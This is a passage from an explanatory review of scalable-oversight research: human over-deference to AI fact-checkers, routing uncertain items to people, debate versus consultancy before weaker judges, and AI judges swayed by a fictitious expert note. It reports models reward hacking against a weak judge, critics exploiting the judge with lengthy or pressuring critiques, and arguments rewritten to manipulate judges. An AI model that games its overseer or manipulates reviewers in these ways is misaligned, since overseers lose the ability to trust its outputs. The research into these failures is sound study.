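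| What the workers saw | Right verdicts where ChatGPT was right | Right verdicts where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the claim** | 61% | 49% |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 79% | 54% |
| **ChatGPT's explanation** | 87% | 35% |
| **Passages and explanation** | 87% | 43% |

Overall, workers with the explanation were right 74% of the time and workers with the passages 73%, compared with 59% for workers who saw only the claim. Workers took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But workers with the explanation could have scored 78% by copying ChatGPT every time, and where ChatGPT was wrong they did worse than people with no help. Showing workers both the explanation and the passages did not clearly solve this problem. Each figure in the right-hand column comes from only about 70 judgements, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

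Workers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which leaves the overseer with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong. Showing workers arguments for both answers reduced over-deference but also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. The same trade-off recurs in debate experiments.

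Later studies used stronger models and many more items. They also tested preventing over-deference altogether by having people judge only some of the items, without seeing the model's verdict on those items.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Routing means using a rule to choose, for each item, between the human's verdict and the model's. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried it with their AI fact-checker. They used 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference answer. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Five or six online workers also judged each sentence, using their own web searches.

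If more than 62% of the AI's usable runs agreed on a verdict, that verdict stood. Otherwise, the workers' majority vote decided. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|
| **280 sentences with the lowest AI confidence** | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| **The other 1,638 sentences** | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) |
| **All 1,918 sentences** | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

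Routing uses the human verdict in the first row and the AI's in the second, which gives 1,713 correct verdicts, or 89.3%. An appendix to the paper reports that the human majority was right on 84.7% of all sentences. With that figure, the majority's accuracy in the second row would rise to about 87%, still below the AI's.

The gain depends on people being more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences. If their accuracy had also fallen to 60%, routing would have achieved nothing. The exact cut-off does not matter much, since routing beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs.

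Routing by confidence also means that no person checks the sentences where the AI is confident, and those contained more than half of its errors. Of about 236 errors, 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences and the other 125 were among the confident ones.

### Evidence without a verdict

Help from the same AI could easily mislead raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, since the AI was wrong about four in ten of them. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, one without help and nine that showed raters different selections drawn from the AI's search results, the quotes it had chosen as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. Each condition had its own group of raters, 72 on average.

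| What the raters saw | Right verdicts where the AI was right | Right verdicts where the AI was wrong | Right verdicts on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| **Search results and chosen quotes** | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| **The same, plus reasoning and verdicts** | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. These are averages for single raters, so they are lower than the majority verdicts above.)

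Showing raters only the evidence was the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts produced a larger gain when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence figure also made raters defer too much to the AI, even without reasoning. A verdict alone had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance. Showing two opposed outputs side by side neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

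Raters deferred too much to the AI despite several warnings that it could mislead them. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than unaided raters offered the same bonus. This suggests that many found the wrong reasoning convincing, and that raters were not simply saving effort.

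The quotes may be safer because they leave the rater to draw the conclusion. If the AI finds a relevant passage and misreads it, a rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. But the 64.0% does not measure how well raters resist bad evidence, because "where the AI was wrong" refers to the AI's verdict, which these raters never saw, and many of the quotes may have been sound. Quotes from an unreliable website might mislead people as much as a wrong verdict would.

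Showing raters search results without the AI's chosen quotes made no difference to their accuracy and took them the longest, so the AI's selection of quotes helped. However, a model whose training rewarded acceptance could learn to manipulate raters by choosing accurate but one-sided quotes. This experiment did not test that risk, because its fact-checker was honest.

### When raters gain practice

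Jain and colleagues needed enough ratings per sentence to take a majority for the combined result, so they reopened the evidence condition to everyone who had taken part before. With evidence, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. In a later wave, raters from the same pool, who had more experience by then, worked with and without help.

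| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| **The AI itself (no routing)** | 87.7% |
| **Unaided raters, first wave** | 89.3% |
| **Raters with evidence, reopened condition** | 91.3% |
| **Unaided raters, last wave** | 90.3% |
| **Raters with evidence, last wave** | 90.5% |
| **Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts, last wave** | 89.3% |
| **The same, plus the AI's confidence, last wave** | 88.9% |

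Among the experienced raters, evidence added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3% therefore can't be attributed to evidence alone, because the raters who reached 91.3% also had more practice. The last wave had fewer ratings per sentence, so its figures are comparable with one another but not exactly with the earlier ones. The best support for the claim that evidence helps is the earlier comparison among separate groups, where it raised a single rater's accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%.

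By the last wave, a single unaided rater was right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters now scored 74.1%, while those who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%. This gap is expected if raters are drawn towards the verdicts of an AI that is right 60.5% of the time. As raters improve, they have more correct verdicts that the AI could lead them to change.

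Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, testing AI help on new raters does not show whether it will still be useful to them months later. A developer that never repeats the test could keep giving its best raters advice that makes their ratings worse.

### Two kinds of help on safety tasks

Fact-checking suits human overseers because they can look things up. Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a plan, or which of two replies a user preferred. Their 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements in three conditions. Two of these, described earlier, were no help and a list of candidate answers from Sonnet. The list was meant to help raters notice when Sonnet's first choice was wrong, and it did not show how confident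 Sonnet was in each answer.

In the third condition, Google's Gemini divided the work with the rater:

1. Gemini states the overall goal and splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It answers each small question several times and treats the agreement among its answers as its confidence.
3. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which the rater can edit, and leaves the others blank for the rater.
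4. It then splits any unresolved questions further or combines the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

The next table gives the majority verdicts. The figures in the first column follow from the published totals.

| | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help, compared with Sonnet** | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
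| **No help, compared with Gemini** | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| **Small questions from Gemini** | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Gemini's help followed the same pattern as Sonnet's. People's average accuracy changed little, but it fell by about 14 points where the model was wrong. Of the items that Sonnet got wrong, people got about 500 right without help and about 280 right with its candidate answers.

The help rarely worked as intended. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the test of deceptive messages and 16% on the test of users' preferences. Gemini was supposed to leave the difficult questions to people, but on the test of cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the answers and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions, so those raters mostly reviewed its work.

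In one item, an AI agent bought shares after several insider tips and then told its manager that it had taken the tips into account. The reference answer was "not deceptive", because the agent had disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters got this right. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all called the message deceptive but were less confident than the unaided raters, so they apparently had doubts and deferred to Sonnet anyway.

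Splitting up a question can mislead raters in another way. Three raters had to identify a Danish film director from a puzzle about birth years. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only the smaller questions, some with answers already filled in. Each rater started from a different filled-in name and arrived at a different wrong director.

### Unsafe plans and the direction of a correction

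Raters decided whether a household robot should carry out various plans. Without help, their majority verdict was right on 89.7% of the unsafe plans, but this fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's small questions. Raters with help were more accurate on the safe plans, but if approving one unsafe plan does as much harm as refusing several safe ones, that gain doesn't make up for the extra unsafe approvals. However, only 11 people gave the unaided verdicts, so a few unusually cautious raters could account for part of the difference.

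Across all tasks, when only one of Sonnet and the unaided majority was right, it was Sonnet about 55% of the time. That is a weak reason to defer to Sonnet, and the average combines very different kinds of dispute. For two of these kinds, Shi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate how often Sonnet would have been right if it had objected to the human verdict.

| Human verdict | Sonnet's verdict | Disputes | Sonnet right |
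|---|---|---|---|
| **The robot should refuse** | The robot should go ahead | 63 | 15 (24%) |
| **The trading report is honest** | The trading report is deceptive | 35 | 4 (11%) |

(The first row leaves out plans with many steps and plans described only in general terms.)

Sonnet accepted too much from the robot and rejected too much from the trader. An overseer who accepted its corrections because of the 55% would have given up 48 justified refusals to prevent 15 needless ones. With a separate record for each kind of task and each direction of disagreement, the overseer would have seen that they should usually keep their own judgment in both rows. The record would also have to be specific to the model. When people refused a robot plan that Gemini accepted, Gemini was right in 14 of 34 cases.

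### Why routing gained so little

A rule that always chose whichever party was right would score 78.0%, the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right plus the 12.7% that only people got right. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which party is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting that measure, and human-model pairing. For each combination, they used the routing rule that scored best on the test items, which nobody could have picked in advance. The results still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better party alone.

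Suppose Sonnet decides by default and a rule sends some items to people. Sending an item to people helps if only they are right, hurts if only Sonnet is right, and otherwise changes nothing. Across all items where exactly one of the two is right, people are right only 45% of the time, so the rule has to select a group of items on which that share is more than half.

Well-calibrated confidence may not help find that group. A model that is right on 65 of 100 items and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 35 answers are wrong. Another model might report 95% on half the items and 35% on the other half, and also be perfectly calibrated. Nearly all of its errors would be in the second half, where a person could look for them.

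The second model has better discrimination, meaning that its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 50%. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73%, Gemini's scored 68%, and agreement among the human raters scored 64%. Developers often improve calibration by rescaling confidence, for example changing every 90% to 75%. This leaves the order of the answers essentially unchanged, so it doesn't help a rule find the errors.

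A signal that finds the model's errors does not help if people make the same errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT‑5‑mini, a small OpenAI model, with online workers on 1,886 items from nine tests. On the items used to evaluate routing some questions to people, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of those items. Routing added 0.4 points, which the study could not distinguish from zero. On tests of deception, the model's confidence did no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

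Shi and colleagues' rules also did poorly on safety tasks. In the robot test, people rightly refused 39 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted in all five of its runs. A rule that compared confidence gave Sonnet the decision on all 39. Shi and colleagues also tried a rule in which another model reads the question and decides who should answer it. Across the tests of unsafe plans, deception and sabotage, both kinds of rule missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. On the other five tests, both missed the same 3 or 4%.

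### Reconciling the results

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether people and AI can do better together, but they largely agree on the effect of showing people the AI's answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who read the AI's reasoning and verdicts scored about 16 points lower on cases the AI got wrong, a drop similar to the one with Sonnet's candidate answers. Both kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tested showed raters proposed answers. They did not test showing evidence alone, so their results don't contradict its success in fact-checking.

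The agreement matters because weaknesses in the safety study could have caused part of the drop. Its conditions ran as separate studies, and the records do not show that the researchers assigned people to them at random. Gemini supplied one kind of help and Sonnet the other, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from the effect of the model. Neither model had web search when helping raters, although the versions used for comparison on factual questions did. The lack of search probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy when raters answered web-search questions with Sonnet's candidates.

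Xu and colleagues found no such drop when they showed people GPT‑5‑mini's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. They describe this as over-reliance, but there was no net loss of correct verdicts. People had few to lose, since without help they were right on only 28% of these items.

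Routing probably worked better in fact-checking because the confidence signal was better and people did well on the uncertain items. The fact-checker's confidence came from dozens of runs on a single kind of task, each with its own web searches. Shi and colleagues used a model's stated confidence or the agreement among five answers, across very different tasks. One of their results supports this explanation. On 240 factual questions that called for web searches, Sonnet alone scored 81.2%, unaided people scored 80.4%, and the best routing rule reached 86.2%. Gemini scored 89.2% on the same questions, and routing added almost nothing.

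Sonnet's lead over people was small partly because Shi and colleagues kept only tests on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that both parties would have errors to correct. A much stronger model would leave fewer errors for people to find, as GPT‑5‑mini did in the study by Xu and colleagues. The raters in all three studies were online workers. Specialists might keep more of their correct verdicts when a model disagrees, as the most experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions.

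The obvious next experiment on safety tasks is to give raters evidence without a verdict. For the trading agent, raters might see the tips it received and the passage in which it disclosed them, but no opinion on whether the report was deceptive. Shi and colleagues recommend testing such help on confidently wrong answers, because a routing rule based on confidence may never send those to a person.

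## Debate and one-sided argument before a weaker judge

The models in those rating studies were meant to help, but a corrector may argue for its own answer whether or not it is true. Researchers study that case with a set-up called consultancy, in which a consultant argues for one of two answers to a judge who knows less and can ask questions before deciding. The researchers choose which answer the consultant defends, usually so that the answer is wrong half the time. In a debate, two equally capable parties argue for opposing answers before the same kind of judge.

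### How a lone correction persuades

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a rater hears from a single expert, the consultant, who may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone questioning a single chatbot is in much the same position. An overseer who receives a correction and hears from nobody else is too. But a consultant often argues for the answer the judge already favours, in which case it is not correcting the judge.

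In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, assess claims such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT‑4o played the consultant and could cite sources. In the 223 sessions where it argued against the judge's initial verdict, judges changed their verdict 74.7% of the time when the consultant was right and 50.7% of the time when it was wrong.

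A judge's being convinced was therefore only weak evidence that the correction was right. It multiplied the odds by about 1.5, and remaining unconvinced roughly halved them. Most of the judges' original verdicts were right, so 140 of the 223 corrections were wrong. The judges fixed 62 errors but gave up 71 right verdicts, and would have done better to refuse every correction. If 77% of the corrections had been right, as for the overseer who erred 30% of the time, the judges would have done better to accept every one, since even those that didn't convince them would have been right about 64% of the time. If accepting a wrong correction is as bad as refusing a right one, judges who respond like this should let the argument decide only when the correction was between 40% and 66% likely to be right beforehand.

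Confidence in a correct answer gives people some protection against false arguments, but they don't often have it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had low confidence, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Arguments for falsehoods did relatively worse against people who were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

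### What an opponent is meant to add

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one model states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, which is more than the judge can count. The model also has to give a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first model then has to split that half, and the process repeats until the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

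The judge only has to follow the last disputed step, not the whole calculation. In complexity theory terms, a judge who sees one answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect play, debate extends this to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy and left the question of whether lies are harder to defend in front of people to experiments.

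In the early successes, the debaters could read something that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues asked judges about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, many from a university debating team, had the full text and could reveal short, verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence obscure, which is hard to do when an opponent can quote it. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT‑4 argued instead of people.

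In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate after a debate between AI models than after a consultancy, the one-sided alternative. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. For AI judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

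*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that this advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, so some of it probably came from the debaters supplying evidence. An AI corrector can supply such evidence when it has read a million lines of code that the overseer hasn't, but not when it merely reasons better about a page they have both read.

### Counting conversions in both directions

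Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and gave the debaters no hidden text. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers called judges who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the groups roughly equal in size. The judge then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them but concluded they were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued in a debate or a consultancy, and the judge chose again.

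This sorting ensured that many judges began with a right verdict and many with a wrong one. If nearly all had begun wrong, any persuasive procedure would have looked good, because few judges would have had a right verdict to lose. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce. The published percentages for this study and the COVID-19 study are enough to work out how many judges switched from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

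| | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology, consultancy** | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| **Technology, debate** | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| **COVID-19, consultancy** | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| **COVID-19, debate** | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |

In both studies, judges corrected about as many of their errors with one adviser as with two opponents. Adding an opponent mainly helped them keep verdicts that were already right. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The argument stops sounding reasonable once the other side mentions that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered service in 1976.

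The technology groups were small, and the one that read debates started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The gap between the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be chance. The difference in how often judges gave up correct verdicts is much harder to attribute to chance. In the COVID-19 study, debate clearly beat consultancy only among judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% accuracy after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. Sceptics finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be chance.

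Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the technology study, their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. After a debate it rose less, from 58% to 68%. Judges' confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Across Carro and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

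### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues put the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT‑5.2** | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| **GPT‑4o** | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| **Gemma‑3‑4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% |

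Only the rise for GPT‑5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant, though Sonnet's fall came close. A lone consultant also lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, a statistically significant drop.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. These models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate, and a persuasive debater could talk them out of what they knew. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, but the model may have been keeping to its assigned role. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that played personas modelled on people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

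*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested when a critic helps a judge that can see the whole task. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's arguments.

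Where the critic helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the two conditions make sense, because an overseer learns little from a critic that knows no more than it does, and an objection it doesn't check gives it only a second opinion.

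### Several judges

To test the effect of voting, Carro and colleagues used existing data to form artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 45 of 72 groups (62.5%). When they gave more weight to more confident judges, the group was right in 47 (65.3%), up from 33 (45.8%) before the debate. This was the best result for people in the study, though the weighting improved the outcome in a net two groups only. In the experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate itself and voting added perhaps four to seven points. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

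Discussion could do harm when the judges were copies of one AI model. In panels of three Sonnets, the researchers gave two the same general belief, true or false, and the third the opposite one. After the debate, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer more often (25.8%) than those with the false belief adopted it (17.7%), even though the judges with the true belief reported more confidence. Panels of seven showed the same pattern, at 16.5% and 8.6%.

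In panels of different models, wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but their members also had varied demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models made the difference. The evidence that falsehood was more persuasive in the uniform panels is also weak, because the gap between right and wrong minorities was not significant after adjustment for confidence. Pressure from the majority is better established. Requiring the three Sonnets to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A developer who uses several judges should therefore record each judge's verdict before the judges see one another's.

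### When the two sides cooperate

A weak judge may not be able to follow an argument between two experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had the models try to resolve their disagreement themselves. The study used 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the source of their disagreement, discussed it, and could change their answers. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave the verdict. Judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% when the models debated and 57.0% when the judge read a separate case from each model.

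Cooperation between the models worked better than debate for the weakest judges but worse for stronger ones. For one pair of models, it was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with two stronger tiers of judges. The stronger judges could apparently learn something from the models' disagreement, which is lost when the models cooperate.

The judges contributed almost nothing to the cooperative result. One of them adopted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Cooperation was slightly less accurate than always siding with the more accurate model in each pair, which would have been right 64.6% of the time, though a judge would have to know which model that was. In about a third of the cases, the two models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The judge then sees no objection that could alert it to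 the error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also relies on the models being honest.

### Arguments built to sway the judge

Having an opponent in the debate protects a judge less well if style can decide the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, the researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to exploit a common weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for longer arguments or technical language. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

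Only 30% of people correctly identified which side's speeches were biased. Those people sided with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The experiment was also more likely to find an effect because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

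The order of speaking mattered more than the rewriting. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. An overseer who reads a correction and then a reply may be giving the corrector an advantage. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nobody told them to focus on it, so they may just have been better judges, but asking an overseer to name the evidence behind a verdict is easy to try.

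### Training debaters against a weaker judge

The 2018 proposal concerned training, which gives a model thousands of chances to learn what a judge will believe. In an early success, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win and found that judges who could not see the underlying text became more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate can reduce reward hacking when the judge is weak. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human rater. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a smaller Gemini model that judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the reference answers. When the judge worked alone, the rewards kept rising but accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to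 write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones then lasted much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training on the reference answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which arguably matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

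The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with the limit, the critiques mixed real faults with capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. They think strong training against any fixed source of reward will probably teach a model to exploit that source unless something prevents it.

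After training, the developer keeps the model's solutions and discards the critic's arguments, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie as long as its pressure improves the solutions. But a model that is useful as an opponent in training can still be a bad corrector. The critic tries to get every objection accepted, so an overseer who reads its arguments as corrections learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects.

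### When to ask for an opposing case

An opposing case takes time to read and can mislead, so an overseer should ask for one only if it could change the verdict. The overseer does not need one when a quick check would settle the matter, as with the program that opened the file outside its folder, or when the corrector's record already makes the correction very likely or very unlikely to be right.

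The COVID-19 study gives a rough idea of the cases in between. After debates, judges changed 45% of their wrong verdicts and 15% of their right ones. A change of mind after a debate therefore multiplies the odds that the correction is right by about three, compared with 1.5 after a lone argument. For the overseer who errs only 5% of the time, 30% of corrections are right. A convincing lone argument raises that to 39%, so the overseer should still refuse. If the correction still convinces the overseer after an opponent has answered it, the chance that it is right rises to 56%, which is enough to accept if accepting a wrong correction is as bad as refusing a right one. On these numbers, the overseer should follow the debate's result when the correction was between 25% and 61% likely to be right beforehand. Rates will differ for other judges and debaters, so an overseer would have to measure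 its own.

The opponent should have the same access to the evidence as the corrector. It should preferably be a different model, so that it is less likely to share the corrector's mistakes. One short reply that identifies something the overseer can check is likely to be more useful than several rounds of argument. The overseer should also let the opponent agree with the correction, because an opponent that must always object gives less information.

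Whether the overseer needs to hear the other side depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. With the earlier thresholds of 10% for "this is unsafe" and 90% for "this is safe", the overseer can accept "this is unsafe" from a reasonably good corrector without hearing the other side, but it can't do the same for "this is safe". For the overseer that receives corrections that are right 77% of the time, a convincing argument heard alone raises the probability that the correction is right to only 83%. An argument that survives an equally capable opponent raises it to 91%, which is above the 90% threshold.

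## When the overseer is itself an AI model

An AI agent that works on a programming task for an hour leaves a record of hundreds of steps. Developers collect far more of these records than people can read, so they have other models judge them. Because the judge has to run on every output, developers often choose a cheaper model than the one under review. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, for example, a small Gemini model supplied the rewards for a larger one. Researchers also use weak models as stand-ins for the people who will one day oversee systems more capable than they are.

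A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because it can judge the same item twice with no memory of the first time. An experimenter can record the model's verdict, add a claim to its instructions, such as "an expert found that this run failed", and ask again. Comparing both verdicts with the reference answer shows whether the model over-deferred or under-deferred. But models don't always repeat their verdicts, so some verdicts will change even if the claim has no effect.

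### A note from an expert who does not exist

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on judges that could open files, query databases and run code to see what an agent had done. Four models judged about 980 agent runs, and automatic checks supplied the reference answers. Each model first judged a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then judged the run three more times with a note saying, without giving reasons, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note was therefore right exactly when the judge's majority verdict had been wrong.

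| Judge | Right verdicts given up | Wrong verdicts repaired | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| **Qwen3‑235B** | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| **GPT‑OSS‑120B** | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |

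All four judges changed wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, so the evidence they found in the files and databases still had some influence. But only about a quarter of the notes were right, and three of the judges lost accuracy. At the rates at which Opus changed its verdicts, it would gain accuracy only if more than 37% of the notes were right. Sonnet's break-even point is 25%, almost exactly the share that were right in the experiment, which is why its accuracy barely changed. Sonnet also had an advantage on the largest set of tasks, repairs to real software, because it had produced the work itself. It changed 3% of its right verdicts on those tasks, compared with 20% elsewhere.

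Some of these changes would have happened without any note. The expert's note overturned 26% of correct verdicts, while a milder note, whose writer admitted to having only skimmed the run, overturned 8%. Ordinary inconsistency can therefore account for at most about eight of the 26 percentage points.

Brown and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, but a judge that believed the note had some reason to defer, because a real expert would probably be right in most disputes with a judge that errs a quarter of the time. That reason is weaker when the judge has already settled the question itself. In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all the records were there and correct, then failed the run out of deference to the expert. A panel of three models compared each judge's reasoning with and without the note, and attributed 67% of Sonnet's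 harmful changes and 75% of Opus's to this kind of deference. In the rest, the judge invented a fault or stopped looking too early, mistakes that the two smaller judges made more often.

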